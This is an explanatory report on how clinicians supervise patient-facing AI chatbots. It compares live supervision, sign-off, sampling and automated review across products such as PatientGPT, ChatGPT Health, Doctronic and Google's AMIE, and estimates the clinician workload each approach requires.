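# How clinicians oversee AI chatbots that talk to patients

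## What it means for a clinician to oversee a chatbot

A patient-facing chatbot is a conversational AI system that sends messages to patients or the public. Most current ones run on large language models, which generate a new reply to each message, so nobody can write or check every answer in advance. People use them to understand laboratory results, ask about side effects, describe symptoms and find out whether they need a doctor. Overseeing such a chatbot requires being able to check what it does and act on the findings, and the overseeing clinician is the licensed professional who has that job. The work varies widely. One clinician may read every message before the patient does, while another sees no messages and only decides, months earlier, which questions the software should decline to answer.

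Responsibility was clearer in earlier uses of AI in patient communication. When software drafts a reply and a doctor reads, corrects and sends it, the doctor is responsible for the message. The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare*, a bioethics briefing, contrasts this with chatbots that patients consult directly, which may bypass clinicians and leave it unclear who is responsible for unsafe advice.

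### Three kinds of patient-facing chatbot

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are built for any subject, and people also ask them about their health. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space inside ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and fitness apps, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the opening of that space to US users in July 2026. OpenAI says the feature is not for diagnosis or treatment. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026), the company also calls it unsuited to clinical use and does not offer the contract that US medical privacy law requires of a hospital's data suppliers. The disclaimer may have little effect. Nick Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute in California,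 points out in WTOP News' *ChatGPT Health wants to help inform you about your health* (2026) that people already use ChatGPT to diagnose and treat disease.

Other chatbots belong to health systems (networks of hospitals and clinics), which offer them to their own patients. Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026) launched PatientGPT in Connecticut in March 2026. K Health, a clinical AI company partly owned by Hartford, developed it. The chatbot is built into the patient portal, the website and app where patients see their results and write to their doctors. It draws on the patient's medical record and can lead to a virtual or in-person visit. Its users already have a care relationship, and usually a record, with the organisation that runs it. Atlantic Health in New Jersey adopted the same product in August (Pennic, 2026, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*).

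The third kind is a clinical product (a chatbot built and offered for a stated medical use) that a company sells or gives directly to consumers. A current example is Amazon's Health AI assistant. According to TechTarget's *Are AI chatbots exposing healthcare's patient engagement limits?*, it answers questions using the user's own health information and can refer people with more worrying symptoms to care. Amazon launched it in January 2026 for patients of One Medical, its primary care business. *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two months later Amazon opened it to people who were not yet patients and offered free telehealth appointments to encourage them to try it.

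These categories overlap. PatientGPT is also a clinical product, and it differs from Amazon's assistant mainly in who can use it. Even that difference may shrink, because Hartford plans a version for people who are new to its system. The kind of chatbot a patient is using is therefore a limited guide to whether a clinician is involved, and in what.

### Individualised advice, and who answers for it

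Individualised advice is a diagnosis or treatment recommendation for one particular person. General health information is the kind that could be printed in a leaflet, such as the fact that Mounjaro, a drug many people take to lose weight, can upset the stomach. A chatbot gives individualised advice if it tells a woman that Mounjaro is causing her stomach pain and that she should skip a dose and wait. Whether that advice is sound depends on facts about her, some of which she may not have mentioned.

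*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, by Xie, Liu and Liu, places the functions of consumer health tools on a continuum of risk. General education, fitness coaching and help preparing for an appointment are at the low end, while medication advice, diagnostic interpretation and guidance on when to seek care are higher up. A chatbot can cover several of these in one session and move from low to higher risk within a few lines. Hartford and K Health say that PatientGPT neither diagnoses nor prescribes, but it does guide people with symptoms on when to seek care, directing them to an emergency room, urgent care or an ordinary appointment. Directing a patient to an ordinary appointment is in effect a judgement about how ill she is, and if that judgement is wrong, the delay can hurt her.

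Medicine expects a named, licensed person to answer for medical advice, partly because patients can seldom check it themselves. In *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, Liu calls this a verification gap and considers it especially hazardous for the roughly 80 million Americans with limited health literacy. A licence makes up for some of the gap because it attests to training and the authority that granted it can revoke it. When the clinician is named, the patient can go back to that person if symptoms get worse, and an investigator can ask what the clinician knew at the time. Liu writes that conventional care relies on auditable processes and clear lines of professional responsibility, whereas responsibility for consumer chatbots is scattered among developers, deploying organisations and health care institutions.

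Someone with clinical training has to supervise a chatbot even if a hospital is legally responsible for it. A hospital can arguably answer for a chatbot as well as an individual doctor can, and is better able to compensate an injured patient. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, told Palmer that a health system that puts its brand on a chatbot takes on much more legal risk than a company with a commercial model. This liability gives the hospital a reason to supervise the chatbot, but it mostly applies after a patient has been harmed.

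### One conversation, from sign-up to follow-up

Suppose the woman with stomach pain lives in Connecticut and opens PatientGPT. Clinicians could have affected what happens to her before she typed anything, by deciding who may use the tool. Hartford lets adults in Connecticut use the chatbot through its portal. A stricter rule could exclude pregnant women or people on chemotherapy, for whom ordinary advice is often wrong.

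Clinicians can also decide in advance what the chatbot may say. If a patient asks a general question about Mounjaro, PatientGPT draws its answer from a large knowledge base and may mention her prescription. If she describes her own symptoms, as users did about a third of the time in Hartford's early testing, the software switches to what Palmer calls a medical intake mode. It then asks questions that come partly from fixed clinical flowcharts, and its tone becomes brusque. At the end it recommends a next step, and if that step is urgent or emergency care, it won't answer anything further. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee limits its assistant much more. TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it* explains that the assistant helps patients write a clearer message to their care team and gives no medical advice, so a person still supplies the answer.

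Under live supervision, a clinician follows the conversation as the woman types and can stop it. According to Palmer, a provider monitored every conversation during Hartford's pilot, but "monitored" could mean that the provider was able to step in or that they read the conversation later. The difference matters to this patient because only a clinician who is present can interrupt a bad answer.

The health system could instead require sign-off, under which a clinician must approve the advice or action before it takes effect. The chatbot would take her history, a doctor would review it with the proposed advice, and she would wait for the doctor's decision. Google has studied a similar arrangement with AMIE, a research system for medical conversation. PatientGPT's ordinary answers reach the patient without this approval. Hartford and K Health say that the tool does not "operate autonomously",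 while TechTarget writes that it autonomously answers medical questions. The companies also say that the software escalates a case, or hands it to a clinician, whenever ambiguity or risk persists. If that is what they mean by not operating autonomously, the two descriptions are compatible. A doctor who then sees the woman by video makes a fresh judgement and is responsible for it, but this happens only if the chatbot refers her and she attends the visit.

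Retrospective review means that a clinician reads the transcript of a patient's conversation with the chatbot, or looks at the decision, after the decision has reached the patient. At full rollout, Hartford planned for providers to read about 20 randomly chosen conversations a day and for a separate AI program to judge all of them. The patient's own doctor can also look at a summary before a visit. The doctor uses the summary to treat her, whereas a reviewer reads her transcript mainly to find out how well the chatbot works.

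Some health systems don't let clinicians see patients' conversations with a chatbot. Epic, which makes the medical record software behind many American patient portals, offers hospitals a chatbot called Ask Emmie. In TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, Epic's research director Trevor Berceau says that the care team cannot see the transcripts. He cites privacy, explaining that openness can build trust in some situations and destroy it in others, and that some patients turn to a chatbot because a symptom embarrasses them. A chatbot can therefore have full access to a patient's record and operate under her hospital's name without her doctor knowing what it told her.

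The last step is deciding what to change. Hartford said it would study each batch of about 1,000 new conversations and report regularly to its AI governance board. Vanderbilt is introducing its assistant clinic by clinic and refining it with data on how patients use it, according to VUMC News. After reading a bad transcript, clinicians may ask for a new flowchart, a ban on a topic, a narrower group of users or a halt to the chatbot's use. Someone may also need to call the patient. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine asked in Palmer's article how anyone would detect harm to a patient if the chatbot underestimated the urgency and no reviewer agent flagged the case, and whether patients could report it themselves.

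If she had asked ChatGPT instead, OpenAI would have decided who may use the tool and how it should respond. OpenAI advises people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help immediately, but she would decide whether to follow that advice. OpenAI's published accounts of the service don't describe any clinician who would watch her conversation, approve the reply or follow up with her.

### Protecting this patient and protecting later ones

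Clinicians can oversee a conversation to protect the patient who is having it, or oversee the product and change the chatbot to protect later patients. Reviewing a transcript can do either, often depending on how soon it happens. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait two days, a reviewer who notices within the hour may still save him by calling, but one who notices a week later can only prevent similar answers to other patients.

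OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes extensive product oversight. A network of more than 260 physicians reviews example responses, writes down what a good answer would contain and identifies ways in which answers fail. Researchers turn this into rubrics and measure new models against them. Automated monitors also scan live traffic for possible factual errors, and OpenAI reports that the share of health responses with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI measured this with its own tool, which cannot count errors it fails to recognise. Even if the figure is accurate, the improvement benefits people who asked later. OpenAI describes no step at which someone contacts a user who received a flagged answer.

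The main advantage of product oversight is that one correction reaches every later user, whereas a clinician who intervenes in a conversation helps only that patient. But the correction does not help the patient whose conversation exposed the fault.

Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* accurately calls the physicians who work with OpenAI advisors, since they test the model on health questions and write realistic scenarios with rubrics. OpenAI says that a physician reviews a new response every few minutes, but these are example responses. Advisors can make a chatbot considerably safer, but a clinician who supervises one has to see what it tells actual patients, or at least a fair portion of it, and needs the authority to restrict or stop it. Readers can't tell from a phrase like "built with physicians" whether the physicians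 have either. Hartford promises "oversight by licensed providers" during its limited test phase, which is closer to supervision, but this refers to a group and doesn't name an individual responsible for a given conversation. Hartford also has a stake in K Health, so it stands to profit from the success of PatientGPT, the tool it supervises.

### The main arrangements

Organisations combine these points of action into a few arrangements. Under full review, a clinician checks every conversation, either live, before the advice takes effect, or afterwards. An organisation can restrict the chatbot to known patients, meaning people it already treats. With sampling, a clinician reads some of the transcripts and judges the chatbot by them. With software-selected review, a screening program picks the transcripts for a clinician to read. An organisation can also use only validated clinical products,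 which testing has shown to perform acceptably for a stated use, population and version. Hartford combines restriction to known patients with a random sample and an automated reviewer. The Utah pilots for prescription renewals move in stages from full review to sampling.

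## Why clinicians cannot read every conversation

Full review is the easiest of these arrangements to explain to a patient, because a clinician sees everything the chatbot wrote. Whether an organisation can staff it depends mainly on how many conversations there are. A short formula gives the number of clinicians:

*clinicians needed = conversations per week × share read × minutes per transcript ÷ reading minutes per clinician per week*

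The share of transcripts read is 1 under full review and 0.01 if clinicians read one in a hundred. Suppose each clinician reads for 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes, a week and spends the remaining hours on notes, meetings and calls to patients. The minutes per transcript are also an assumption, since real reading times depend on the length of the conversation and what the clinician must decide.

### The workload at two chatbots

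Doctronic, a New York company, has a chatbot that gives users four possible diagnoses and treatment plans for free. Users who want a doctor can pay $39 for a video visit. In September 2025 Doctronic was handling 50,000 visits a week, according to PYMNTS's *Doctronic Raises $20 Million for AI-Powered Health Guidance Platform*. At 5 minutes per transcript, reading all of them would take 250,000 minutes a week, or about 139 clinicians each reading for 1,800 minutes a week.

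The company has grown since then. In *Round co-led by Abstract and Lightspeed follows 15× growth* (2026), Doctronic claimed more than 300,000 unique visitors a week. Doctronic and Simple HealthKit, a home-testing company, gave the same figure when they announced a partnership. One visitor may start several conversations and another none, but if each started one, full review would take about 833 clinicians.

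Doctronic employs 50 doctors, according to TBPN Digest's *Doctronic raises $40M Series B for AI-native care platform* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Adam Oskowitz. If all 50 stopped seeing patients and read for 30 hours a week, they would have 18 seconds for each of the week's 300,000 visitors. With that staffing, the company's statement that its AI reasons "under physician oversight" can hardly mean that its own doctors read every consultation. Hiring enough readers would also cost more than the company earns. Reading 300,000 transcripts a week at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or $130 million a year at an assumed $100 an hour. Doctronic reports eight-figure annualised revenue, meaning less than $100 million.

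The numbers are far larger for a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI counted more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health in July 2026, up from 230 million in January. Many of their questions are short, so 2 minutes per transcript is a more reasonable assumption than 5.

| Chatbot and date | Conversations a week, at one per visit or person | Minutes per transcript | Clinicians to read all | Clinicians to read 1 in 100 |
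|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, September 2025 | 50,000 | 5 | 139 | 1.4 |
| Doctronic, 2026 | 300,000 | 5 | 833 | 8 |
| ChatGPT, January 2026 | 230 million | 2 | 256,000 | 2,560 |
| ChatGPT, July 2026 | 300 million | 2 | 333,000 | 3,330 |

The Association of American Medical Colleges projects that the United States will be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, according to Akido (2026), a company that runs clinics. Reading the conversations of ChatGPT's users would take almost four times that many clinicians, although those users are spread around the world and the projection covers only the United States.

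One conversation per person a week is probably an underestimate. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask health questions. Over seven days, that makes 280 million daily visits by about 230 million people, an average of at least 1.2 days per person. OpenAI also reports billions of health messages a week. If the total were only 2 billion, each person would send about nine messages, and a reviewer would have 2 minutes to read all nine and the replies.

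But many of these conversations, such as those about comparing insurance plans, don't need a clinician to check them. About a third of the users in Hartford's early testing described their own symptoms. If the same share held for ChatGPT, reading only those conversations would still take about 111,000 clinicians. The physicians who work with OpenAI have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses in total, equivalent to less than 0.04% of the health messages ChatGPT receives in a week.

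### Nights, queues and long transcripts

The formula averages over the whole week, but patients also write when clinicians are off work. OpenAI reports that seven in ten US health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm local time, so reviewers who keep office hours would be away for most conversations. The figure is not evidence of a peak at night. Those hours on five weekdays make up only 45 of the week's 168, so 73% of conversations would fall outside them if people wrote at an even rate.

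If Doctronic had its 833 reviewers, they worked from 8am to 5pm on weekdays, and conversations arrived evenly, about 112,500 transcripts would pile up between Friday evening and Monday morning. That is nearly two days' work for the whole team. Because new transcripts would keep arriving, the backlog would shrink by only about 17,000 a day, and the team would not clear it until 5pm on Friday, when the next weekend's backlog would start. A patient who wrote at 6pm that Friday would wait at least 62 hours for someone to read the conversation.

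Reviewers could work in shifts instead. Keeping one reader on duty around the clock takes between five and six clinicians, each working 30 hours a week, no matter how few patients write. A hospital with fewer than about 2,000 conversations a week would need more staff to cover all the shifts than to read the transcripts.

Chance causes delays as well. Conversations don't arrive at neat intervals, and a reader with just enough time on average falls behind when several come together. A standard model of a queue has one reader, random arrivals and reading times that are mostly short but sometimes long. In that model the average wait before reading starts is

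*average wait = minutes per transcript × u ÷ (1 − u)*

where *u* is the share of working time that the reader spends reading. With 5-minute transcripts, the average wait is 20 minutes if the reader is busy 80% of the time. It rises to 45 minutes at 90%, 95 minutes at 95% and more than eight hours at 99%. The workload formula leaves no spare time at all, and at that level the queue never settles. Planning for reviewers to be busy 80% of the time raises Doctronic's requirement from 833 to about 1,040.

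A large team with one shared queue can work closer to its limit, because someone is usually free to take the next transcript. It loses some of this advantage if it must divide the work by language, specialty or state licence. A shared queue also doesn't help with predictable surges, such as those on Monday mornings.

Long conversations slow the queue even if the average reading time stays the same. If nine transcripts in ten take 2 minutes to read and the tenth takes 32, the average is still 5. With one reader who is busy 90% of the time, a transcript would then wait about 95 minutes on average, compared with about 23 if every transcript took exactly 5 minutes to read. The long transcripts may also be the ones that most need careful reading, since a patient with several illnesses and a dozen medicines has more to explain. A reviewer who is behind and losing focus has a strong reason to skim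 them.

If a clinician reviews a conversation late, the patient may already have acted on the chatbot's answer. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes a California teenager who died after ChatGPT told him that a combination of substances was safe to take. A review the next morning would probably have come too late for him. The article also describes a lawsuit by a Florida man who alleges that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, because of ChatGPT's advice. According to Fierce Healthcare, he claims that the advice delayed his care. If the delay lasted hours or days, a clinician who read the conversation promptly might have had time to call him.

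Sign-off prevents patients from acting on advice that no clinician has read, but it makes them wait in a queue. The woman with stomach pain would get her answer only after a clinician had reached her case. Live supervision avoids the queue but takes up a clinician's time for the whole conversation, including the minutes when the patient is typing or looking for a medicine bottle.

### When review saves clinicians' time

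A health system might accept this workload if the chatbot freed more clinician time than the review used up. For a single conversation, that happens only if reviewing it takes less time than the consultation it replaces. Many conversations replace no consultation at all, so the condition for a whole service is stricter:

*minutes per transcript < share of conversations that replace a consultation × minutes per consultation*

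Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, told reporters that the average US appointment lasts less than 15 minutes, according to Fierce Healthcare. Even if appointments lasted the full 15 minutes, spending 5 minutes reviewing each conversation would save time only if more than one conversation in three replaced an appointment. If one in ten did, the clinician would spend 5 minutes per conversation to save an average of 1.5. Calls to patients after a bad answer and visits the chatbot recommends would take up more of the clinician's time.

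Doctronic's business shows how doctors can work faster and still have more work overall. Oskowitz told TBPN Digest that the AI system lets a doctor see 15 or more patients an hour instead of four. He called this roughly an order of magnitude, but going from four to 15 is slightly less than a fourfold gain. The figure comes from the company and describes doctor visits after the patient has used the chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how long a transcript takes to read.

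Oskowitz also said that most of the value comes from consultations that would not otherwise happen. People ask about things they would never take to a doctor, such as what to eat with high cholesterol, and he thinks there could be 10 to 100 times as many consultations if care were effortless. If each consultation took 4 minutes of a doctor's time instead of 15, a tenfold increase would require 2.7 times as many doctor hours. Doctors would save time overall only if consultations grew less than 3.75-fold.

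The extra consultations may be worth having, but reviewing them takes time. The clinicians who could review transcripts already answer patients' messages and write up their visits. OpenAI describes a family doctor in Miles City, Montana, who uses AI to draft her visit notes so that she has more time for patients who travel hours to see her. If she spent that time reading chatbot transcripts, she could not spend it with those patients.

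### Giving clinicians less to read

Each alternative to full review lowers one of the numbers in the workload formula. Restricting a chatbot to known patients reduces the number of conversations. Sampling and software-selected review reduce the share that clinicians read. A validated clinical product with a narrow purpose attracts fewer conversations, and good test results may justify reading a smaller share of them. At 5 minutes each, the 20 or so transcripts that Hartford planned to read every day would take one clinician less than two hours.

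Some clinicians would rather narrow the product so that they can still review every conversation. Tod Stillson, a family doctor in rural Indiana who founded the telemedicine company ChatRx, takes this position in *AI chatbots and patient safety need physician design* (2026). He notes that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health each week, and that a doctor who reviews a technology company's model outputs is not responsible for any patient's outcome. He argues that patients will use AI whether or not doctors approve, so physicians should decide what a product may do before anyone writes the code and should remain accountable for each case.

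ChatRx covers 39 acute conditions. Its software asks structured questions and assigns each patient to one of four pathways: treatment, a viral illness that needs no medication, an examination in person, or emergency care. Stillson writes that a licensed physician reviews every "qualified encounter" and authorises every diagnosis and prescription. It is not entirely clear from his wording whether a physician also reviews the cases of patients whom the software sends elsewhere. Covering so few conditions keeps the physicians' workload down, but ChatRx does not take questions about chemotherapy or puzzling laboratory results, which ChatGPT will answer.

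Stillson reports no missed emergencies in thousands of encounters. This is encouraging, but he runs the company, and zero misses in 3,000 encounters would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,000. The company also may not have heard about patients who later became seriously ill and went to a hospital unfamiliar with ChatRx.

### When the alternative is no doctor

Supporters of lightly supervised chatbots object that a doctor's visit is the wrong standard for people who can't get one. PYMNTS quotes a Doctronic co-founder saying it takes more than three weeks to see a primary care doctor, whether in rural Montana or New York City. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) cites a Sacred Heart University survey in which 38% of respondents faced long waits for appointments and 24% found it hard to book one at all. Stillson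 describes a parent who can't tell whether her child's sore throat needs a doctor. She can't get an appointment that day and the nearest urgent care is 40 minutes away, so she guesses. A rule requiring clinicians to read every conversation would leave her guessing again if it kept a free chatbot from answering her.

Distance accounts for only a small part of this demand. OpenAI counted about 580,000 health messages a week from Americans who live more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, compared with billions worldwide. People who live near a hospital may still be unable to pay for a visit, take time off work or find a doctor who accepts new patients.

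The evidence on whether a chatbot does better than guessing differs by product. Stillson cites an Oxford study in *Nature Medicine* in which people who used chatbots for medical decisions did no better than those who relied on Google or their own judgement. He also cites a study in *NEJM AI* of patients in Portugal who used Ada Health's symptom checker, which physicians helped to design. The share who chose the right place to seek care rose from less than one in three before using it to nearly two in three afterwards. The access argument is therefore better supported for a clinical product like Ada's than for the general-purpose chatbots most people use.

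A chatbot can also leave someone worse off than no advice would if it talks them out of care they would otherwise have sought. Alexander said that OpenAI's latest models correctly recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time in the company's evaluations, according to Fierce Healthcare. Suppose the rate is exactly 99% with real users, and one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users has an emergency. The chatbot would then fail to recommend emergency care to 3,000 people a week who need it. Some of them would have stayed at home anyway, but others would have gone to hospital if they hadn't asked the chatbot.

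Tanzeem Choudhury, chief of health innovation at Cornell Tech, says that AI can widen access to care but that users need better protection. She told CBS News that users currently have to decide for themselves when to take a concern to a professional, which an elderly or cognitively impaired person may not manage. Wider access is a good reason not to require clinicians to approve every answer, since users would again have to wait for a clinician. It is a much weaker objection to reading transcripts afterwards, which delays no answers and would take about eight clinicians at Doctronic if they read one in a hundred.

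## Reviewing every conversation

Clinicians can read every chat at a clinic that runs a few dozen a day, though not at a service as large as ChatGPT. The clinic still has to decide whether they read during the chat (live supervision), before the patient gets any advice (sign-off), or soon after the chatbot sends each message. The timing affects how long patients wait and which mistakes a clinician can still correct.

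### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the most closely watched trial of a medical chatbot. The trial tested Google's AMIE between April and November 2025 on patients who had booked an urgent care visit at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE from home up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about the complaint, summarised its understanding and invited corrections. It then named possible diagnoses, with a disclaimer that the patient should discuss them with a clinician. Any chatbot that takes a history can miss a question, and one that also names diagnoses can frighten patients or wrongly reassure them.

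Supervision worked as follows. The patient joined a secure video call and shared their computer screen. A physician helped with the set-up if necessary, turned off their own camera and microphone, and watched the whole chat. Seven board-certified internal medicine physicians took turns in this role. Their training told them to interrupt in any of four situations:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
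- the exchange with the AI was causing the patient significant distress
- the physician saw potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

When the chat ended, the physician debriefed the patient on the same call, answering concerns and correcting any errors. A different clinician then saw the patient at the booked appointment. The researchers first tried this process with ten patients, then paused recruitment and read the transcripts to check that the supervision was working. They did not change the protocol.

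The supervisor was looking at the patient's screen, so both read each reply at the same time. The supervisor could not keep a patient from reading a wrong diagnosis, but could correct it within minutes, before the patient was likely to act on it.

### What zero stops can show

Of 114 patients who started, 100 completed the chat, and no supervisor stopped a conversation under the four criteria. This is a good result, but 100 chats are too few to rule out a problem that is uncommon and still important. If every chat has the same probability *p* of needing a stop, the probability of seeing none in 100 is

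*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰*

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, though the real rate may be far lower. In a service with 300,000 conversations a week, roughly Doctronic's weekly number of visitors, a 3% rate would mean 9,000 that a physician should have stopped.

Halfway through, after 50 completed chats, the team also replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the research system lacked computing power and AMIE had become slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected only a minimal loss of performance. If the two models are treated as separate products, each had no stops in 50 chats, which is compatible with a true stop rate of almost 6%.

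The patients were also easier to serve safely than the general public would be. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Patients had to have a record at the practice, list English as their main language and own a laptop or desktop computer. Even so, two patients who passed this screening turned out during the chat to want help with an excluded concern, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Their charts had listed a different reason for the visit. The researchers removed both from the study, whereas a public chatbot would have had to continue the conversation.

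Patients also knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can lead a language model to give worse answers. Because nobody in the study needed emergency care, the trial could not test whether AMIE sends emergency patients to hospital in time.

### Three remarks or six

The preprint (the version released before journal publication) lists three occasions when supervisors addressed patients without stopping the chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient was not having one. Another told the patient which changes would call for emergency care. A third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming.

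The journal version, which Libnanews' *AMIE* dates to 8 October 2026, has a higher count. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* places the paper in *The Lancet* and reports one hallucination (a false statement made up by the software) and clinical clarifications in five cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six", presumably because the hallucination could have occurred in one of those five cases.

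The hallucination is probably the misdated operation. If so, the increase comes entirely from clarifications, which went from two to five. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that supervisors added missing clinical information in these cases. The journal version may use a broader definition that counts small additions the preprint left out, but the press reports don't explain the change. It doubles the apparent rate, from 3% of chats to about 6%. On either count, supervisors corrected or added to conversations that met none of the criteria for stopping, so "no safety stops" does not mean that AMIE made no mistakes.

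A mistake can also look harmless to a supervisor and cause trouble later. One treating clinician rated the chat as somewhat harmful to a patient. AMIE had listed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, as a possible diagnosis, and TechTarget reports that the patient seemed to have become more anxious. Lymphoma may have been reasonable to list, but to catch the problem, the supervisor would have had to foresee how the patient would feel about it over the following days.

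### The burden on supervisors

In interviews after the study, the seven supervisors said the hardest part was getting patients started. They had to help with logins, microphone permissions and screen sharing, and some patients needed guidance throughout the set-up. Once the chat was running, the supervisors mostly watched. They considered AMIE thorough and compared it to a resident, a qualified doctor still in specialist training. Chats with older patients were often long because these patients typed slowly, took many medicines or had complicated histories.

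A physician therefore spends the most time on the patients whose conversations most need supervision. If set-up, chat and debrief take 30 minutes in total, supervising 100 patients takes 50 physician hours. Among the preprint's three remarks, the clearest safety gain from that work is the advice to one patient about when to seek emergency care. One physician could perhaps watch two or three chats at once, since patients type slowly, but the Boston study used one-to-one supervision, so it provides no evidence that this would be safe.

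Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the method uses a lot of resources and suggest that it can serve as a gold standard for safety oversight. That use is sensible in research, because an early trial needs to find out what goes wrong and a physician who sees everything can tell the developers. The method makes less sense as a permanent arrangement, because the physician could often have interviewed the patient in the same time.

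### When the next clinician has not read the transcript

The Boston patients had a second safeguard, since each was due to see a clinician who had been sent the transcript and a summary. But clinicians did not always read them. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment. In 16 of the 60 cases (27%), the clinician had not had a chance to review either document beforehand. Clinicians confirmed reading at least one document in the other 44, fewer than half of the 98 visits.

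The main cause was that AMIE was not connected to the clinic's medical record software, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the clinician, sometimes too late. Some clinicians also complained that transcripts arrived outside the time they set aside to prepare for clinic, so they reviewed the same patient more than once. When a resident saw the patient, the transcript went to the resident and not to the senior doctor responsible for approving the plan.

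Better software could fix much of this. Clinicians who read the material found it helpful in 33 of the 44 cases, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did at the visit. But a health system can't count a treating clinician as a reviewer just because it sent them a file. It has to check that they opened it, and preferably require them to record what they decided.

### Sign-off with g-AMIE

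A chatbot under sign-off must discuss a patient's illness without revealing its diagnosis, even when a worried patient asks. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces g-AMIE, or "guardrailed AMIE", a version of AMIE built for this purpose. g-AMIE must withhold all individualised advice, which in this study also covers tests, referrals and lifestyle changes.

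Three programs divide the work. The first takes a general history from the patient, forms a list of possible diagnoses that the patient doesn't see, and asks further questions to distinguish between them. It then gives the patient a summary to correct and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. The second program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individualised advice, in at most three attempts so that the patient isn't kept waiting. When one simulated patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

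After the interview, the third program writes a SOAP note, a standard type of medical record. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (the likely diagnosis and alternatives) and plan. The program also drafts a message to the patient with the proposed diagnosis and next steps.

The physician reviews all this on one screen, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. The patient's main complaint is at the top, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. If the summary looks odd, the physician can check it against what the patient wrote. They can edit the note and the draft message but not the transcript. They then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

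### How the simulation worked

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. Each case had a known diagnosis, a list of appropriate next steps and ten "red flag" questions about warning signs. An actor played the same case three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two control groups. One group was 20 early-career primary care doctors. The other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, clinicians trained to do some of a doctor's work, often under a doctor's supervision. Both groups worked by text and followed g-AMIE's rules, which required them to withhold their advice and write a note for the reviewer.

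Twenty more experienced primary care doctors reviewed the cases without knowing whether software or a person had conducted the interview. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Another group of doctors then rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
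|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the rater found no individualised advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |

A language model scored the diagnoses against the known answers, and human doctors judged the other two measures. g-AMIE also covered more of the red flag questions, 64.2% compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups. No competent clinician would ask every one of them, so a score below 100% is not in itself a failing. But unasked questions are a weakness of sign-off, because a reviewer reading a transcript cannot see the answer to a question nobody asked and has to notice that the question is missing.

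The 90% figure for withholding advice depends on what counts as individualised advice. In the remaining 10% of cases, the rater judged none of g-AMIE's replies to be definitely individualised advice. One borderline reply told a patient it would help to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of them. A health system that adopts this arrangement will have to decide many borderline cases itself.

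### Whether the reviewing doctors improved the advice

Sign-off is worth the wait only if the reviewer improves the advice or catches it when it is dangerous, and the evidence on this is not encouraging. After the reviewers edited g-AMIE's notes, the raters found the diagnoses better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13, whereas editing tended to improve the human groups' diagnoses. The raters also thought the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, though the reviewers had approved nearly all the messages.

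There are several possible explanations. g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so changes had more room to worsen them than to improve them, and Vedadi and colleagues point out that some of the difference may be regression towards the mean (unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average). Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about the purpose of a note, as some reviewers edited with billing or the next doctor in mind. Many edits added a warning or a more urgent level of care, which matters a great deal to the occasional patient but may hardly change a quality score.

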